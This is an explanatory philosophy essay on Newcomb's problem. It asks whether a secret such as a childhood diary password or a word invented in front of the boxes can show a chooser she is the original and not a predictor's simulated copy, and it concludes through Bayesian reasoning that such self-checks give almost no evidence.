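# Can a Secret Prove You Are the Original and Not a Predictor's Copy?

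## Newcomb's problem and the question of which one you are

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice. A person picks between two offers of money after a predictor has forecast the pick and arranged the money accordingly. The predictor has an excellent record, which it could have earned by building a copy of each person, presenting the copy with the same offers, and watching what it does. Someone who knows that the predictor works this way also has to worry that they might be the copy.

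Suppose a woman facing the offers has that worry. When she was nine, she chose "marzipan" as the password for her diary, and she has never told anyone. She reasons that the predictor has never heard the word, so no copy it builds could know it. Since she does know it, she concludes that she must be the original and can ignore the copy when she chooses.

If the step about the predictor holds, the rest of the argument follows. But a predictor may or may not be able to give a copy a word that nobody ever told the predictor, depending on how it works. Whether the woman should care depends on what difference being the original makes.

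### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) describes how Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993. In the usual version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the person begins to deliberate, a predictor forecasts the choice, then puts the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or leaves the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nobody can change the contents afterwards.

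| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers point to the predictor's record: people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Two-boxers compare the payoffs within each column of the table. The predictor has already made its forecast, and whatever it was, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Nozick added a friend who can see into both boxes but is not allowed to speak. The chooser still knows that the friend would advise taking both.

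Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people "divide almost evenly" over what it is. Professional philosophers lean towards two-boxing. In a 2009 survey, 31% chose two-boxing and 21% one-boxing, and most of the others did not know the problem well enough or had not made up their minds. In 2020, the figures were 39.0% and 31.2%, according to the article *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

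The two answers reflect two general theories of choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose effects are expected to be best. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. These definitions closely follow the wording of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in *Can You Control the Past?* (2021). He adds that the theories differ over the word "if" in "what should I expect if I do this?" A CDT agent holds fixed the probability of everything the act cannot influence, while an EDT agent updates on having done the act, as on any other evidence.

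Let p be the probability that the million is already in the box. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the agent takes both boxes without needing to know p.

For EDT the accuracy of the predictor matters. Call it R, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. A one-boxer gets the million when the predictor was right. A two-boxer always gets the $1,000, and gets the million on top only when the predictor was wrong:

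- value of one-boxing = R × $1,000,000
- value of two-boxing = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

With R at 0.9, the expected value is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing is ahead whenever 1,000,000R > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R). This simplifies to 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, so R must exceed 0.5005. The two theories therefore conflict even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) reached the same figure from a general formula, (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million.

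In this calculation, an agent who follows EDT has to use probabilities based on everything she knows, including private facts. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, therefore requires that in a genuine Newcomb problem, nothing the chooser privately knows should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy in her own case. If the woman thought that her diary word made her harder to predict than other people, R would no longer be the right number for her. But she wants to use the secret to find out which of two beings she is, a question she could still have even if she were perfectly predictable.

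### How a predictor could be right

Nozick's version of the problem doesn't specify how the predictor works, and for a long time most of the people who argued about it didn't either. The simplest method is to use statistics about types of people. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, what they read and perhaps how they tend to reason about Newcomb's problem. A predictor with church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, plus data on how earlier participants chose, might reach an accuracy of 0.8 there. That is well above 0.5005 and requires only existing technology. Because this method doesn't copy anyone, a woman who faces this predictor has no reason to wonder whether she is the original or a copy, and no use for "marzipan".

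Neal argues, however, that accuracy of the order of 0.9999 would require simulating the particular person's thoughts. At a moment this report calls the scan, the predictor measures the person's brain and body in great detail. It then simulates the person's coming deliberation on a computer, faster than real time, and fills the boxes according to what the simulated person does, before the real person starts to deliberate. The simulation has to include the room as well as the brain, since a choice may depend on whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation or an old memory happens to surface. Present technology is nowhere near capable of this, and Neal allows that it may be impossible in principle.

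Sources disagree about whether a very good predictor must model the whole person. The forum essay *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* relies on the claim that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), holds that whoever can predict this choice can predict everything else about the person. Nate Soares disagrees in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a reply to Carlsmith. He describes a predictor called Omicron who cannot tell what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether you will one-box. Omicron looks only at the part of you that settles simple decision problems, so it can predict the choice without modeling your memories and passing thoughts.

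Soares seems to be right about people with a settled view on Newcomb's problem, since one would hardly need a brain scan to predict what a convinced two-boxer will do. But he grants that the choice engages much more of a person who is still wavering. The woman with the diary is wavering, and her reasoning relies on a private memory. She is the kind of participant whose choice a coarse model is most likely to get wrong, so predicting it is most likely to require a thought simulation.

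### The replica's point of view

Lewis discussed simulation as early as 1979, calling it the potentially predictive process "par excellence". The predictor makes a replica of the chooser, puts it in a replica of the chooser's predicament, and sees whether it takes its thousand. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate copied atom for atom, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. Lewis also allowed for poor replicas, since even an unreliable one can exceed the reliability threshold of 0.5005. He would take the thousand however reliable the process, because his choice does not affect whether the million is there.

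Lewis did not ask whether the "me" who reasons this way might be the replica. A good enough replica would go through the same reasoning and would also think of itself as the person whose choice somebody is trying to predict. Leslie (1991) raised a related objection, arguing that if I have a true double in the other half of the universe, I can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. He thought Lewis had failed to accept what his own observations implied. But this objection is about what I can bring about through a double, not about which of the two I am.

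In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) says that he wrote a paper on that question about twenty years earlier and that the journal *Mind* rejected it. Aaronson arrived at the question independently in a November 2005 blog post, as did a blogger called Count Iblis a month later.

Getting from "the predictor simulates me" to "I may be the simulation" requires a premise about minds. Neal relies on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states work together, not on what the system is made of. On that view, a detailed enough simulation of the woman is itself conscious. It experiences sitting before two boxes, and nothing in the experience marks it as simulated. Someone who rejects functionalism can hold that the simulation is not conscious. In that case the woman can tell that she is the original from the fact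 that she is conscious, and again she doesn't need a password.

We should also expect the copy not to know that it is a copy, for a practical reason. Carlsmith imagines that the simulated person wakes in a room with a message on the wall saying that this is the simulation, while the real person sees the opposite message. The simulated person could then one-box, the predictor would put in the million, and the real person could take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, making the prediction wrong. A predictor who wants to be right has to build copies that cannot tell what they are, and a copy that was conspicuously missing a childhood memory would be a poor one by that standard.

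It matters whether the woman is sure she is the original, because the two-boxer's table describes the original's position. A copy that chooses one box causes the predictor to fill the real box. Neal argues that an agent who cannot tell which it is, and who cares about what the original receives, should therefore take one box even under CDT. A working proof of being the original would be useful to the woman because it would restore the simple argument that the boxes are already filled and both are better than one.

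### Beliefs about where one is

A self-locating belief is about who, where or when one is in the world, whereas most beliefs are about what the world is like. The woman may know that the predictor scanned one woman and ran one copy, that both find themselves facing boxes, and every other fact about the arrangement, and still not know which of the two she is. Philosophers represent this with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a position marked in them, and she is uncertain which position is marked as hers.

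The best-known puzzle of this type is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga set out in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she knows the rules but cannot tell what day it is, because her memories are the same on both days. Philosophers disagree about whether she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3.

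Soares thinks it is a mistake to ask which one you are when the copies are exact. He holds that "you" refers to both identical instances of a person before they have seen anything different, and that there is no fact beyond the physical facts about which one is you. People who disagree about whether the question is real can still agree that answering it would require the original to have something the copy lacks, and the secret is supposed to be that thing.

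### Three ways of using a secret

No standard work on Newcomb's problem seems to state the password argument explicitly. The closest argument is in Aaronson, who imagines an objector offering to prove he is the "real" one by pinching himself, and answers that the simulated double says and does exactly the same. The diary word is a similar illustration, and the idea behind it takes at least three forms.

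"Marzipan" is an old memory meant to show that whoever has it lived the original's life. This assumes that the predictor is a researcher who builds a copy from interviews, school grades and whatever else can be learned from outside. Even then, the memory could convince only the chooser. A bank can check a password against its own records, but nobody else has a record of a word its owner never shared, so reciting it would prove nothing to the predictor or a bystander.

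A more cautious chooser will grant that a brain scan may have picked up the diary, so she waits until she is sitting in front of the boxes and then makes up a word, such as "otter-lamp". The word did not exist when the predictor scanned her, so it is meant to prove that her current thinking is happening after the scan and outside the predictor's machinery. As before, the proof is addressed only to herself. But she now imagines the copy as something like a photograph, complete at the moment of the scan and unable to make up a word of its own.

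With the private resolve, the chooser tries to create a difference between herself and the copy, rather than find one as she did with the diary word. She tells herself that only the real her has decided to take both boxes, and that the copy, who has made no such decision, will take one. The resolve is aimed at the predictor as much as at herself, since if it worked the forecast would fail and she would collect $1,001,000, as in the case of the writing on the wall. But in that case somebody else had put different words into the two rooms, whereas here she has to produce the difference by an act of will that a good copy would also perform. Carlsmith gives nearly the same task to two perfect software twins in identical rooms, who each have a whiteboard and are promised ten million dollars if the two boards end up different. He says they will fail, however whimsical the impulse they act on.

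## How a predictor comes to know a secret you have told no one

A predictor that works from a brain scan can copy a secret you have never told anyone. The woman with the diary word misses this when she assumes that a predictor could have the word only if she had told somebody. If she can still recall "marzipan" thirty years later, something in her brain stores it, and a scan detailed enough for a thought simulation records it too. The copy will then remember the word whenever it thinks about the diary. The predictor itself may never learn the word, because it only has to run the copy, see how many boxes the copy takes and fill the real box to match.

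That settles the matter if the woman knows that the predictor uses thought simulation, but she may know only that it is usually right. In 2005 Aaronson tried to show that the predictor's success implies that it has the chooser's private memories.

### From the choice to the memory

In Aaronson's example, a chooser sits in front of the boxes, mind wandering. The predictor's arrogance reminds the chooser of Andrew, a counselor at Camp Kirkville who once lectured the chooser about hiding candy bars under the bed. On a whim, the chooser counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To forecast this choice reliably, a predictor would need to know about the camp, the counselor and the candy bars. It would also have to foresee that this memory would surface and that the chooser would start counting. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a later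 version of the argument, Aaronson uses the name of a first-grade teacher instead, and adds that nobody can say in advance which aspects of a person will matter.

He calls the task of predicting whether you will take one box or two "you-complete". The term is modeled on one from computational complexity theory, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and any method for solving it would also yield a method for solving every other problem in the class. By analogy, anyone who can reliably predict your choice can predict anything else about you.

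Wolfgang, a commenter on the blog post, objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes the chooser will take and can ignore the chooser's inner feelings. Aaronson replied by comparing this to the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Someone who could solve it for every program could also find out whether a program will ever enter a particular state, by rewriting the program to stop exactly when it enters that state and then determining whether the rewritten program stops.

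A chooser can rewrite herself in much the same way. She can pick any yes-or-no question about her private life, such as whether her diary word has an even number of letters, and adopt the rule "one box if yes, both if no". A forecast of her choice then also answers the question. Her word, "marzipan", has eight letters, so she takes one box.

Aaronson's post combines this reduction with a definition: "'You' are anything that suffices to predict your future behavior." By that definition, an outsider who could predict a person as well as that person can would be running another copy of them, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. A student at the lecture pointed out that a machine that can simulate one person can presumably simulate others, so it would be all of them at once. Aaronson conceded that "you-hard" might be the better term, since the simulation has to create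 a copy of you but may create other things too.

The definition concerns what to call a predictor that can already forecast everything a person does. The argument relies entirely on the reduction to show that a predictor that is right about the boxes can also forecast everything else the person does.

### How much one correct forecast shows

Suppose the woman's password is a string of twenty zeros and ones instead of a word. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, such strings. She decides to take one box if the seventh digit is 1 and both boxes if it is 0. The digit is 1, she takes one box, and she finds the million.

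If the predictor foresaw her rule, it needed only one more bit of information, the seventh digit, to make its forecast. The other nineteen digits could be anything, so 524,288 passwords fit the forecast. The predictor may not even have known the seventh digit, because a guess would have been right half the time.

She could have picked any of the twenty digits, so there are twenty possible rules. If the predictor would have been right whichever rule she had adopted, it has the whole password, because its twenty forecasts written in order would spell it out. A predictor that falls short of near-perfect reliability across the rules has much less. The table assumes that the predictor's errors on different digits are independent.

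| Accuracy on each rule | Digits right, on average | Chance of having the whole password |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 70% | 14 | about 1 in 1,250 |
| 90% | 18 | about 12% |
| 99.99% | almost 20 | about 99.8% |

The chooser in the camp story counts letters, which is a slightly different kind of rule because the answer depends on the entire memory. The equivalent for the password would be to take one box if the number of ones is odd. A predictor that knew nineteen of the digits and had no clue about the last would then have to guess. But a correct forecast would still convey only one bit. A predictor that wrongly believed the counselor's name was Robert would also have counted 27 letters.

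So the reduction shows less about a single choice than the comparison with the halting problem suggests. Solving the halting problem requires being right about every program, including all the rewritten ones, whereas the predictor has to be right about only one person, who adopts one rule or none. Aaronson told another commenter that the predictor must be able to predict the boxes and anything else "to which that choice might be sensitive". If "might" covers every rule the woman could have adopted, the predictor needs the whole password. If it covers only the rule she did adopt, the predictor needs just one digit, or none if she never thinks about the password while choosing.

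### A word made up after the scan

A predictor doesn't need a record of a secret word if it can work out what word the chooser will come up with. This applies even to "otter-lamp", which the more cautious chooser makes up in front of the boxes. That word seems harder to discover than "marzipan" because it did not exist when any scan was made.

Neal gives an example of a result that the chooser doesn't know but others could calculate. Someone decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. Most people know their number but have never added up its digits, so to them the result is about as unpredictable as a coin toss. If the number is 555-0142, the sum is 22 and the person takes one box. Anybody who had the number and foresaw the rule could have done the sum first, so the chooser's surprise at the result is no evidence that it would surprise anyone else.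 Neal puts "randomization" in quotation marks when he describes this, and allows that a sufficiently accurate simulation of the person's thoughts might predict the result.

Making up a word is a longer process, but the same point applies if the process is deterministic, meaning that the state of the brain and the room at one moment fixes their state at the next. The woman looks for something unusual, notices the lamp on the desk, remembers an otter from a television program and combines the two into "otter-lamp". A copy with the same brain state, in a simulated room with the same lamp, does all of this too. The simulation runs faster than real time and finishes before she begins to deliberate, so the copy arrives at the word first. Only a physically random event in the process could prevent this.

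In Carlsmith's whiteboard case, the authorities copy an AI system that is stipulated to be deterministic and show both twins exactly the same simulated room. Either twin can get any sentence it likes onto the other's board by writing it on its own board, but it cannot make the boards differ, even for $10 million. If one twin switches from "up" to "down" at the last moment to try to break the match, the other makes the same switch.

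He also describes a version of the case in which the authorities make the copy on Monday and the twins write on Friday. On Monday neither twin knows what it will write, but Monday's state, the program and Friday's inputs together determine the words. Someone could check this by taking a copy of Monday's state that had been in isolated storage all week, running it on Friday's inputs, and seeing the same words appear. Likewise, if the woman is scanned on Monday and makes up her word on Friday, not having thought of it by Monday does not protect her.

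She might reply that a new idea is different from a sum, because nobody can know an idea before someone has had it. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox*, which uses an approach to physics that frames laws in terms of which transformations are possible, accepts this premise and still finds no obstacle to prediction. It treats free will as the capacity to create knowledge. On this view, the only way to predict what a creative person will come up with is to simulate them, and the simulation is creative in the same sense. The idea appears in the simulation first, and the predictor fills the boxes afterwards. If this is right, the originality of her secret weakens her case, because the harder it is to get to "otter-lamp" by any shortcut, the more likely it is that a predictor who got there ran a copy of her.

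The surroundings have to match too. If the simulated desk has no lamp, the copy will probably make up some other word. One commenter on Aaronson's post thought that differences in the environment would always give two copies different input, and concluded that no such predictor could exist. Aaronson called the position defensible but preferred to assume a predictor that simulates the whole environment. Another commenter asked about people who take advice from friends, since the predictor would have to model the friends too. This is why Neal requires the examination and deliberation rooms to be isolated from the outside world.

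### Right about the boxes without the word

The main objection to this is that a predictor can correctly predict which boxes you will take without knowing your password. Wolfgang suggested this when he wrote that the predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain. He later added that if the argument for one-boxing became famous, the predictor could just check whether a person had heard of it and accepted it.

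A commenter called Cheshire Cat raised a different objection to the reduction, which is that people have limited powers of computation and so can't base a choice on just any aspect of themselves. A predictor might be able to tell that someone will have quark spaetzle for dinner without knowing whether they will end up with an odd or even number of research papers. This narrows what a chooser can build into a rule, but it doesn't help the woman much, because she can easily recall a word and count its letters.

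Wolfgang's point is more damaging, because she may never use the word at all. Soares's predictor Omicron, who foresees the choice of boxes but not the drawing on the whiteboard, depends on this possibility. Soares explains the difference with two games. In a stag hunt, two players do best if they both go for the stag, but either can settle for a hare alone. Two people who understand the game can do the same short calculation and both go for the stag. In the second game, each player draws a picture that would make a child laugh, and they get a bonus if the pictures match. They might both aim for something obvious, but Soares expects them to fail to match, because a drawing brings in personal details that they don't share. He thinks predictors that can foresee the choice of stag are much more common in real life than predictors that can foresee the drawing.

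He also thinks that people have some say in which kind of problem they present. Someone can let a recent train of thought influence the decision, or can reduce it to an abstract problem with two options and four payoffs. Someone who does the latter might say, "I one-box because the argument convinced me," and a predictor could learn that much from a conversation. He and Aaronson therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Both would accept that if the choice depends on the camp memory, the predictor needs the memory. They differ over whether the mere possibility of such a choice means that every good predictor must be ready for it. Soares has the better argument here, because a predictor can have an excellent record with people who never count letters.

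Carlsmith's twins suggest that as a model of you gets coarser, it will fail to predict a made-up word before it fails to predict how many boxes you take. He considers versions with small errors in the copying, or with a blue hat on one twin and a red hat on the other. Such differences might make the twins write different things on their whiteboards, but he thinks they would very probably still press the same button when offered a choice between two payoffs. The made-up word is like the writing on the board, and the number of boxes is like the button.

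A student at the lecture suggested that limited data would usually be enough to predict people well, and Aaronson agreed that this was probably true. In a class at Berkeley, he had asked people to type "f" or "d" in whatever order they liked while a simple program guessed the next key. The program was right between 70% and 80% of the time, mainly because people alternate too much when they try to be random. One student, who said he "just used his free will", held it to exactly 50%, but Aaronson could not beat it himself, even though he knew how it worked.

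A run of twenty such keystrokes is a twenty-digit password made up on the spot. If the program predicts each keystroke correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole run right about once in 1,250 attempts. That is far better than guessing, but the program still misses the password almost every time, even though it predicts single keystrokes well.

Prediction by categories needs even less information about the individual. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor sorts people by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimeters. These four questions give sixteen categories, and the predictor bases each prediction on how often earlier participants in the same category took one box.

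One of his worked examples divides people into two groups. The larger group contains 80% of people, and 5% of them take one box. In the smaller group, 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in a person's group, it is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, it can forecast one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, well above the 0.5005 threshold, even though all it knows about each person is their group.

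Neal also discusses a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky falsely told forty people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers to several dozen questions about similar games. The psychologists found afterwards that a simple rule applied to those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, since the psychologists chose it using the same forty people. Still, the result suggests that a coarse model can predict people's choices better than chance using only their answers from a session of about 40 minutes.

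None of these methods would give a predictor "marzipan" or "otter-lamp". The private resolve is different, because when a chooser secretly decides to take both boxes, and does so, her secret is what the predictor is trying to forecast. Even a coarse model has to predict the resolve correctly to be right about her. It could do so without reproducing her thought, for instance from the fact that most people who reason as she does end up taking both.

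If the predictor uses only a coarse model of the woman, there may be no copy that she could be. In that case she is the original, and the predictor doesn't know her word. But remembering the word doesn't show her this, because she would remember "marzipan" just as well if the predictor had scanned her brain and run a simulation. And if the predictor used a coarse model, she would still be the original even if she had never kept a diary. She needs evidence about how the predictor works.

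### Testing the predictor

Practice is one source of such evidence. Carlsmith imagines playing Newcomb's problem over and over with Monopoly money before the real game. The player reaches for one box and lunges for the other at the last moment, tries ever more complicated chains of reasoning, and even takes hallucinogens, but the predictor is right every time. Carlsmith's point is that the player starts to feel able to decide what the opaque box contains, and expects the same pattern in the real game.

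The woman could use the practice rounds to test the predictor's method by playing twenty rounds and silently tying her choice in each to a different digit of her password. If the predictor has no access to the digits, it should be right about ten times. If it is right all twenty times, luck is a very poor explanation, because the chance of guessing every choice correctly is about one in a million. The trial lets her observe whether the predictor is reliable across many rules, which was only hypothetical when she made a single choice.

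A perfect score would not quite prove that the predictor has a detailed model of her. An anonymous commenter on Aaronson's post argued that someone who saw a predictor succeed every time should suspect a trick first. A stage magician who changed the box's contents after the choice would have the same record. The rules of Newcomb's problem exclude such a switch, but a person in the room would have to rule it out for herself.

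If the woman's predictor gets only ten out of twenty practice rounds right, it may still be right about the real choice, though the score would suggest that it relies on a coarse model. Carlsmith accepts that his argument works best with very fine-grained prediction, because people playing for nothing are free to use arbitrary methods, such as counting the letters in a sentence they have just made up. He doubts that a predictor could realistically predict such choices. It might be accurate only when real money is at stake and people think about the payoffs.

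Without a trial of this kind, she has only the predictor's overall record, and different kinds of error can produce the same record. In his 2006 paper, Neal compares two cases. In the first, the simulation is highly accurate, but a careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly. These mistakes don't depend on who the participant is, so nobody has reason to think that they in particular can beat the game. In the second, the simulation fails when a participant happens to think of some particular argument, so certain people are harder to predict than the average suggests.

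His 2026 paper gives an example of the second sort, in which a predictor is right 99% of the time and appears to go by whether people are philosophy graduate students. One contestant, a graduate student, used to be a military intelligence officer. She could reasonably wonder whether the 99% applies to her, since the predictor could reach that figure without any skill at predicting the few students with her background. A woman whose choice depends on a word in her diary is in a similar position, unless the predictor's record is so good that it leaves hardly any room for exceptions.

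### Near-perfect accuracy

Neal argues that a record like that requires thought simulation. He starts with a predictor that tries to improve its predictions by adding more categories. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give more than a million categories, and the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of participants to learn how people in each one behave. It can avoid this problem for a while by using a statistical model that considers attributes only in pairs, which needs just 231 parameters. But if it goes on to add details of brain anatomy, down to the strengths of individual synapses, each person will differ so much from everyone in the data that general patterns are of little use. The predictor can use such detail only if it understands how the brain works well enough to simulate the person's thoughts.

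He concludes that a predictor can't reach an accuracy of around 0.9999 without simulation, because some participants' thoughts about the choice vary too much. In 2006 he said that anyone who wants to treat such accuracy as a serious possibility should at least hint at how a predictor could achieve it without simulation or backward causation. Carlsmith is less sure that simulation is necessary, and mentions that a predictor might instead use genes or observations of many similar people.

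The disagreement depends partly on who takes part. Suppose a coarse model is always right about people with settled views but no better than chance about people who tie their choice to a private fact. If one participant in a hundred does this, the model's accuracy cannot exceed 99.5%. For it to reach 99.99%, no more than one participant in 5,000 could do so. The model might reach that accuracy without any simulation in a population of committed one-boxers and two-boxers. But Neal's version of the problem has to include people who are inclined to think carefully and may change their minds, which makes his conclusion much harder to avoid.

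Neal has doubts about whether anyone could simulate a human being this well. It would be possible in principle if physics were classical, because the predictor could measure every molecule as precisely as it liked. In the actual world, nobody can duplicate a quantum state without disturbing it. A predictor might be able to measure coarser features of the brain without harm, but whether thinking depends only on those features is an open question. Neal guesses that the predictor could produce a conscious being quite similar to the participant, but that for some participants this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently. The choice might depend on a detail of a memory, or on the exact strength or timing of a reaction.

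An imperfect simulation of that kind would probably be more reliable for the woman's old word than for her new one. "Marzipan" has survived thirty years of sleep, illness and distraction, so its storage probably doesn't depend on very fine detail. "Otter-lamp" depended on where she happened to look and what came to mind a second later, so the copy could easily share the old word but make up a different new one. To that extent the cautious chooser's plan is better than relying on the diary, though the new word is protected by the limited precision of the scan and the simulation, not by her thinking of it afterwards.

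Neal thinks these difficulties disappear for an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer. Engineers build such machines so that their states can be duplicated, whatever quantum effects occur in the hardware. If the agent deliberates in an artificial environment with no outside input, such as a video feed, a predictor can run a duplicate in the same environment on a faster computer and get a perfect forecast. Neal sets this case aside because the standard problem is about human beings. But Carlsmith's twins are in this situation, so the predictor learns both a stored password, which is part of the state it duplicates, and any word the agent makes up later, which appears first in the faster run.

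## Why checking the secret yourself tells you nothing

A woman who accepts that the predictor may have run a copy of her can still try to find out whether she is that copy. She thinks of her diary, remembers the secret word "marzipan", and takes this as a sign that she is the original. How much she learns from this depends on how likely a copy would be to remember the word too.

### What a pass is worth

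Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, applies the rule to the question of whether he lives in a computer simulation. For the woman it reads:

- odds of being the original after a pass = odds before × P(pass | original) / P(pass | copy)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A pass is good evidence that she is the original if the ratio is large, but her odds do not change if it is 1.

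A self-check has only two inputs, her state of mind, s, and her surroundings, e, so we can write its result as f(s, e). In a faithful thought simulation, the copy has the same s and the same e, and f gives the same result for both of them. If the original passes with probability a, so does the copy. Let p be the woman's credence, before the check, that she is the original. Her credence after a pass is:

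- p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × a) = p

Her probability stays where it started, whether that was 1/2 or, for some other reason, 0.9. What the starting probability should be is a separate question.

The copy remembers the word as she does, but she presumably calculated as if it had to guess. If a copy had one chance in 100 of guessing correctly, the likelihood ratio would be 100, and a pass would raise her probability of being the original from 50% to about 99%. She can make the check harder by spelling the word backwards or recalling the color of the ink, but the answers are still functions of s and e, and the copy does equally well.

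Neal assumes this result in his analysis of thought simulation. He supposes that nothing you privately know, such as that you hated your decision theory course, bears on whether you are the real participant. Such assumptions need a defense. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) points out that if you have no reason to think some evidence is more likely for a human than for a simulated person, it doesn't follow that you have a reason to think it is equally likely for both. He is right, but the woman does have a reason to think her evidence is equally likely for both. The predictor started the copy from her brain state and gave it the same room, so whatever she finds when she searches her memory, the copy finds too.

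Checking the word gives her a little evidence if the copying is imperfect. Suppose one copy in 100 comes out with no diary word at all. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.99, and a pass raises her probability of being the original from 50% to 50.25%. A pass would be stronger evidence if the predictor left such gaps more often, but its record with people like her would then be worse, since a copy without any word would not reason about passwords as she does.

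### A copy with the wrong word

The copy would pass its own check even if it remembered the wrong password. Suppose a man chose "harbor" as his password and told nobody. The predictor's scan blurs that memory, and its software fills the gap with something plausible, so the copy remembers choosing "walnut". When the copy checks whether it knows the password, it compares "walnut" with the word it remembers choosing, finds that they match, and concludes that it must be the original.

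Let w be the word the original chose and m the word remembered by the man doing the checking. He wants to know whether m = w, but he can only recall w from memory, and what he remembers is m. He therefore compares m with itself, a test anyone would pass with any word. Because the original never told anyone the password, nobody could correct a copy who remembered the wrong one. Only a record outside the predictor's control would let him test m against w.

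A chooser therefore gains nothing by finding a secret that is hard to copy if she will only check it herself. A slightly inaccurate simulation might make up "badger-kettle" instead of "otter-lamp", but it would be just as sure as the original that it had made up its word after the scan, and it would have no record of the original's word to compare with its own.

The man might write his password on a slip of paper before he enters the building, then take it out and read it in front of the boxes. But a thought simulation has to include his clothes and whatever is in his pockets, so the copy takes out a slip as well. If the predictor reconstructs the slip from the same faulty record as the memory, the copy's slip reads "walnut", just as the copy remembers. Showing the slip to a friend in the room doesn't help either because, as Neal remarks, if he is the one in the simulation, the friend may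 not really be there.

The slip gives slightly more evidence than memory alone, because the predictor might photograph it correctly and still get the memory wrong. The copy would then remember "walnut" and read "harbor". Suppose this happens to 6% of copies, and 2% of originals also find a mismatch because they forgot their word or wrote it down carelessly. Someone who starts out 50% confident of being the original should drop to 25% after finding a mismatch, but rise only to 51% after finding a match. A predictor that notices the discrepancy can remove this small gain by changing the slip to agree with the memory.

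### Resolves and pinches

The private resolve to take both boxes is part of the chooser's state of mind, so a faithful copy has it too and draws the same conclusion from it. The resolve is therefore no better a test, even though it concerns what the chooser is doing now.

An unfaithful copy might not, but the predictor's accuracy limits how much she could learn. Suppose that when an original takes both boxes, her copy has done the same with probability R. Copies must then take both boxes at least R times as often as originals do, so the likelihood ratio of "I am taking both boxes" in favor of being the original cannot exceed 1/R. For R = 0.9999 that is about 1.0001, which would raise her probability of being the original from 50% to at most about 50.0025%. Neal also assumes the reverse, that when a copy takes both boxes, its original does so with probability R. Then originals and copies take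 both boxes equally often, and the ratio is exactly 1.

Pinching yourself, as an objector in Aaronson's post offers to do, fails for the same reason. A pinch tests the body and nerves rather than memory, but a copy that felt nothing would notice and start to deliberate differently from the original. To forecast correctly, the predictor has to simulate the pain too, so feeling it doesn't tell you whether you are the original or the copy.

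In a reply to a commenter, Aaronson says that the predictor must create another instance of you at least at the moment of choice, and that you should be unsure whose thoughts you are having whenever they are relevant to the boxes. Checking the secret earlier, before this doubt arises, doesn't help. Yesterday, at home, before any scan, the woman could have recited "marzipan" and correctly noted that she was the original, because no copy existed yet. But in front of the boxes she only remembers doing this, and the copy has the same memory.

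### Trusting your memory

She might object that people rely on memory all the time without checking it. She remembers choosing "marzipan" as her diary password when she was nine, so she should believe she did. The copy never chose a diary password, so she should also believe she is not the copy.

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga answers an objection of this kind with a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he doesn't remember waking before. If he trusted his memory, he would conclude that it was 1:00. Elga thinks this would be a mistake, because O'Leary knows that at 2:00 he wouldn't remember an earlier waking either.

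Elga agrees that we should trust our memories by default. You can rely on your memory that nobody has tickled you in the last five minutes. But if you are sure that tickling makes so little impression on you that you would have forgotten it by now, not remembering it gives you no reason to think it didn't happen. At 9:00, just after somebody locked him in, O'Leary was confident that his state of mind would occur only once in history. At 1:00 he is confident that it occurs twice and that his memories are misleading on one of the two occasions, and this belief defeats his trust in his memory.

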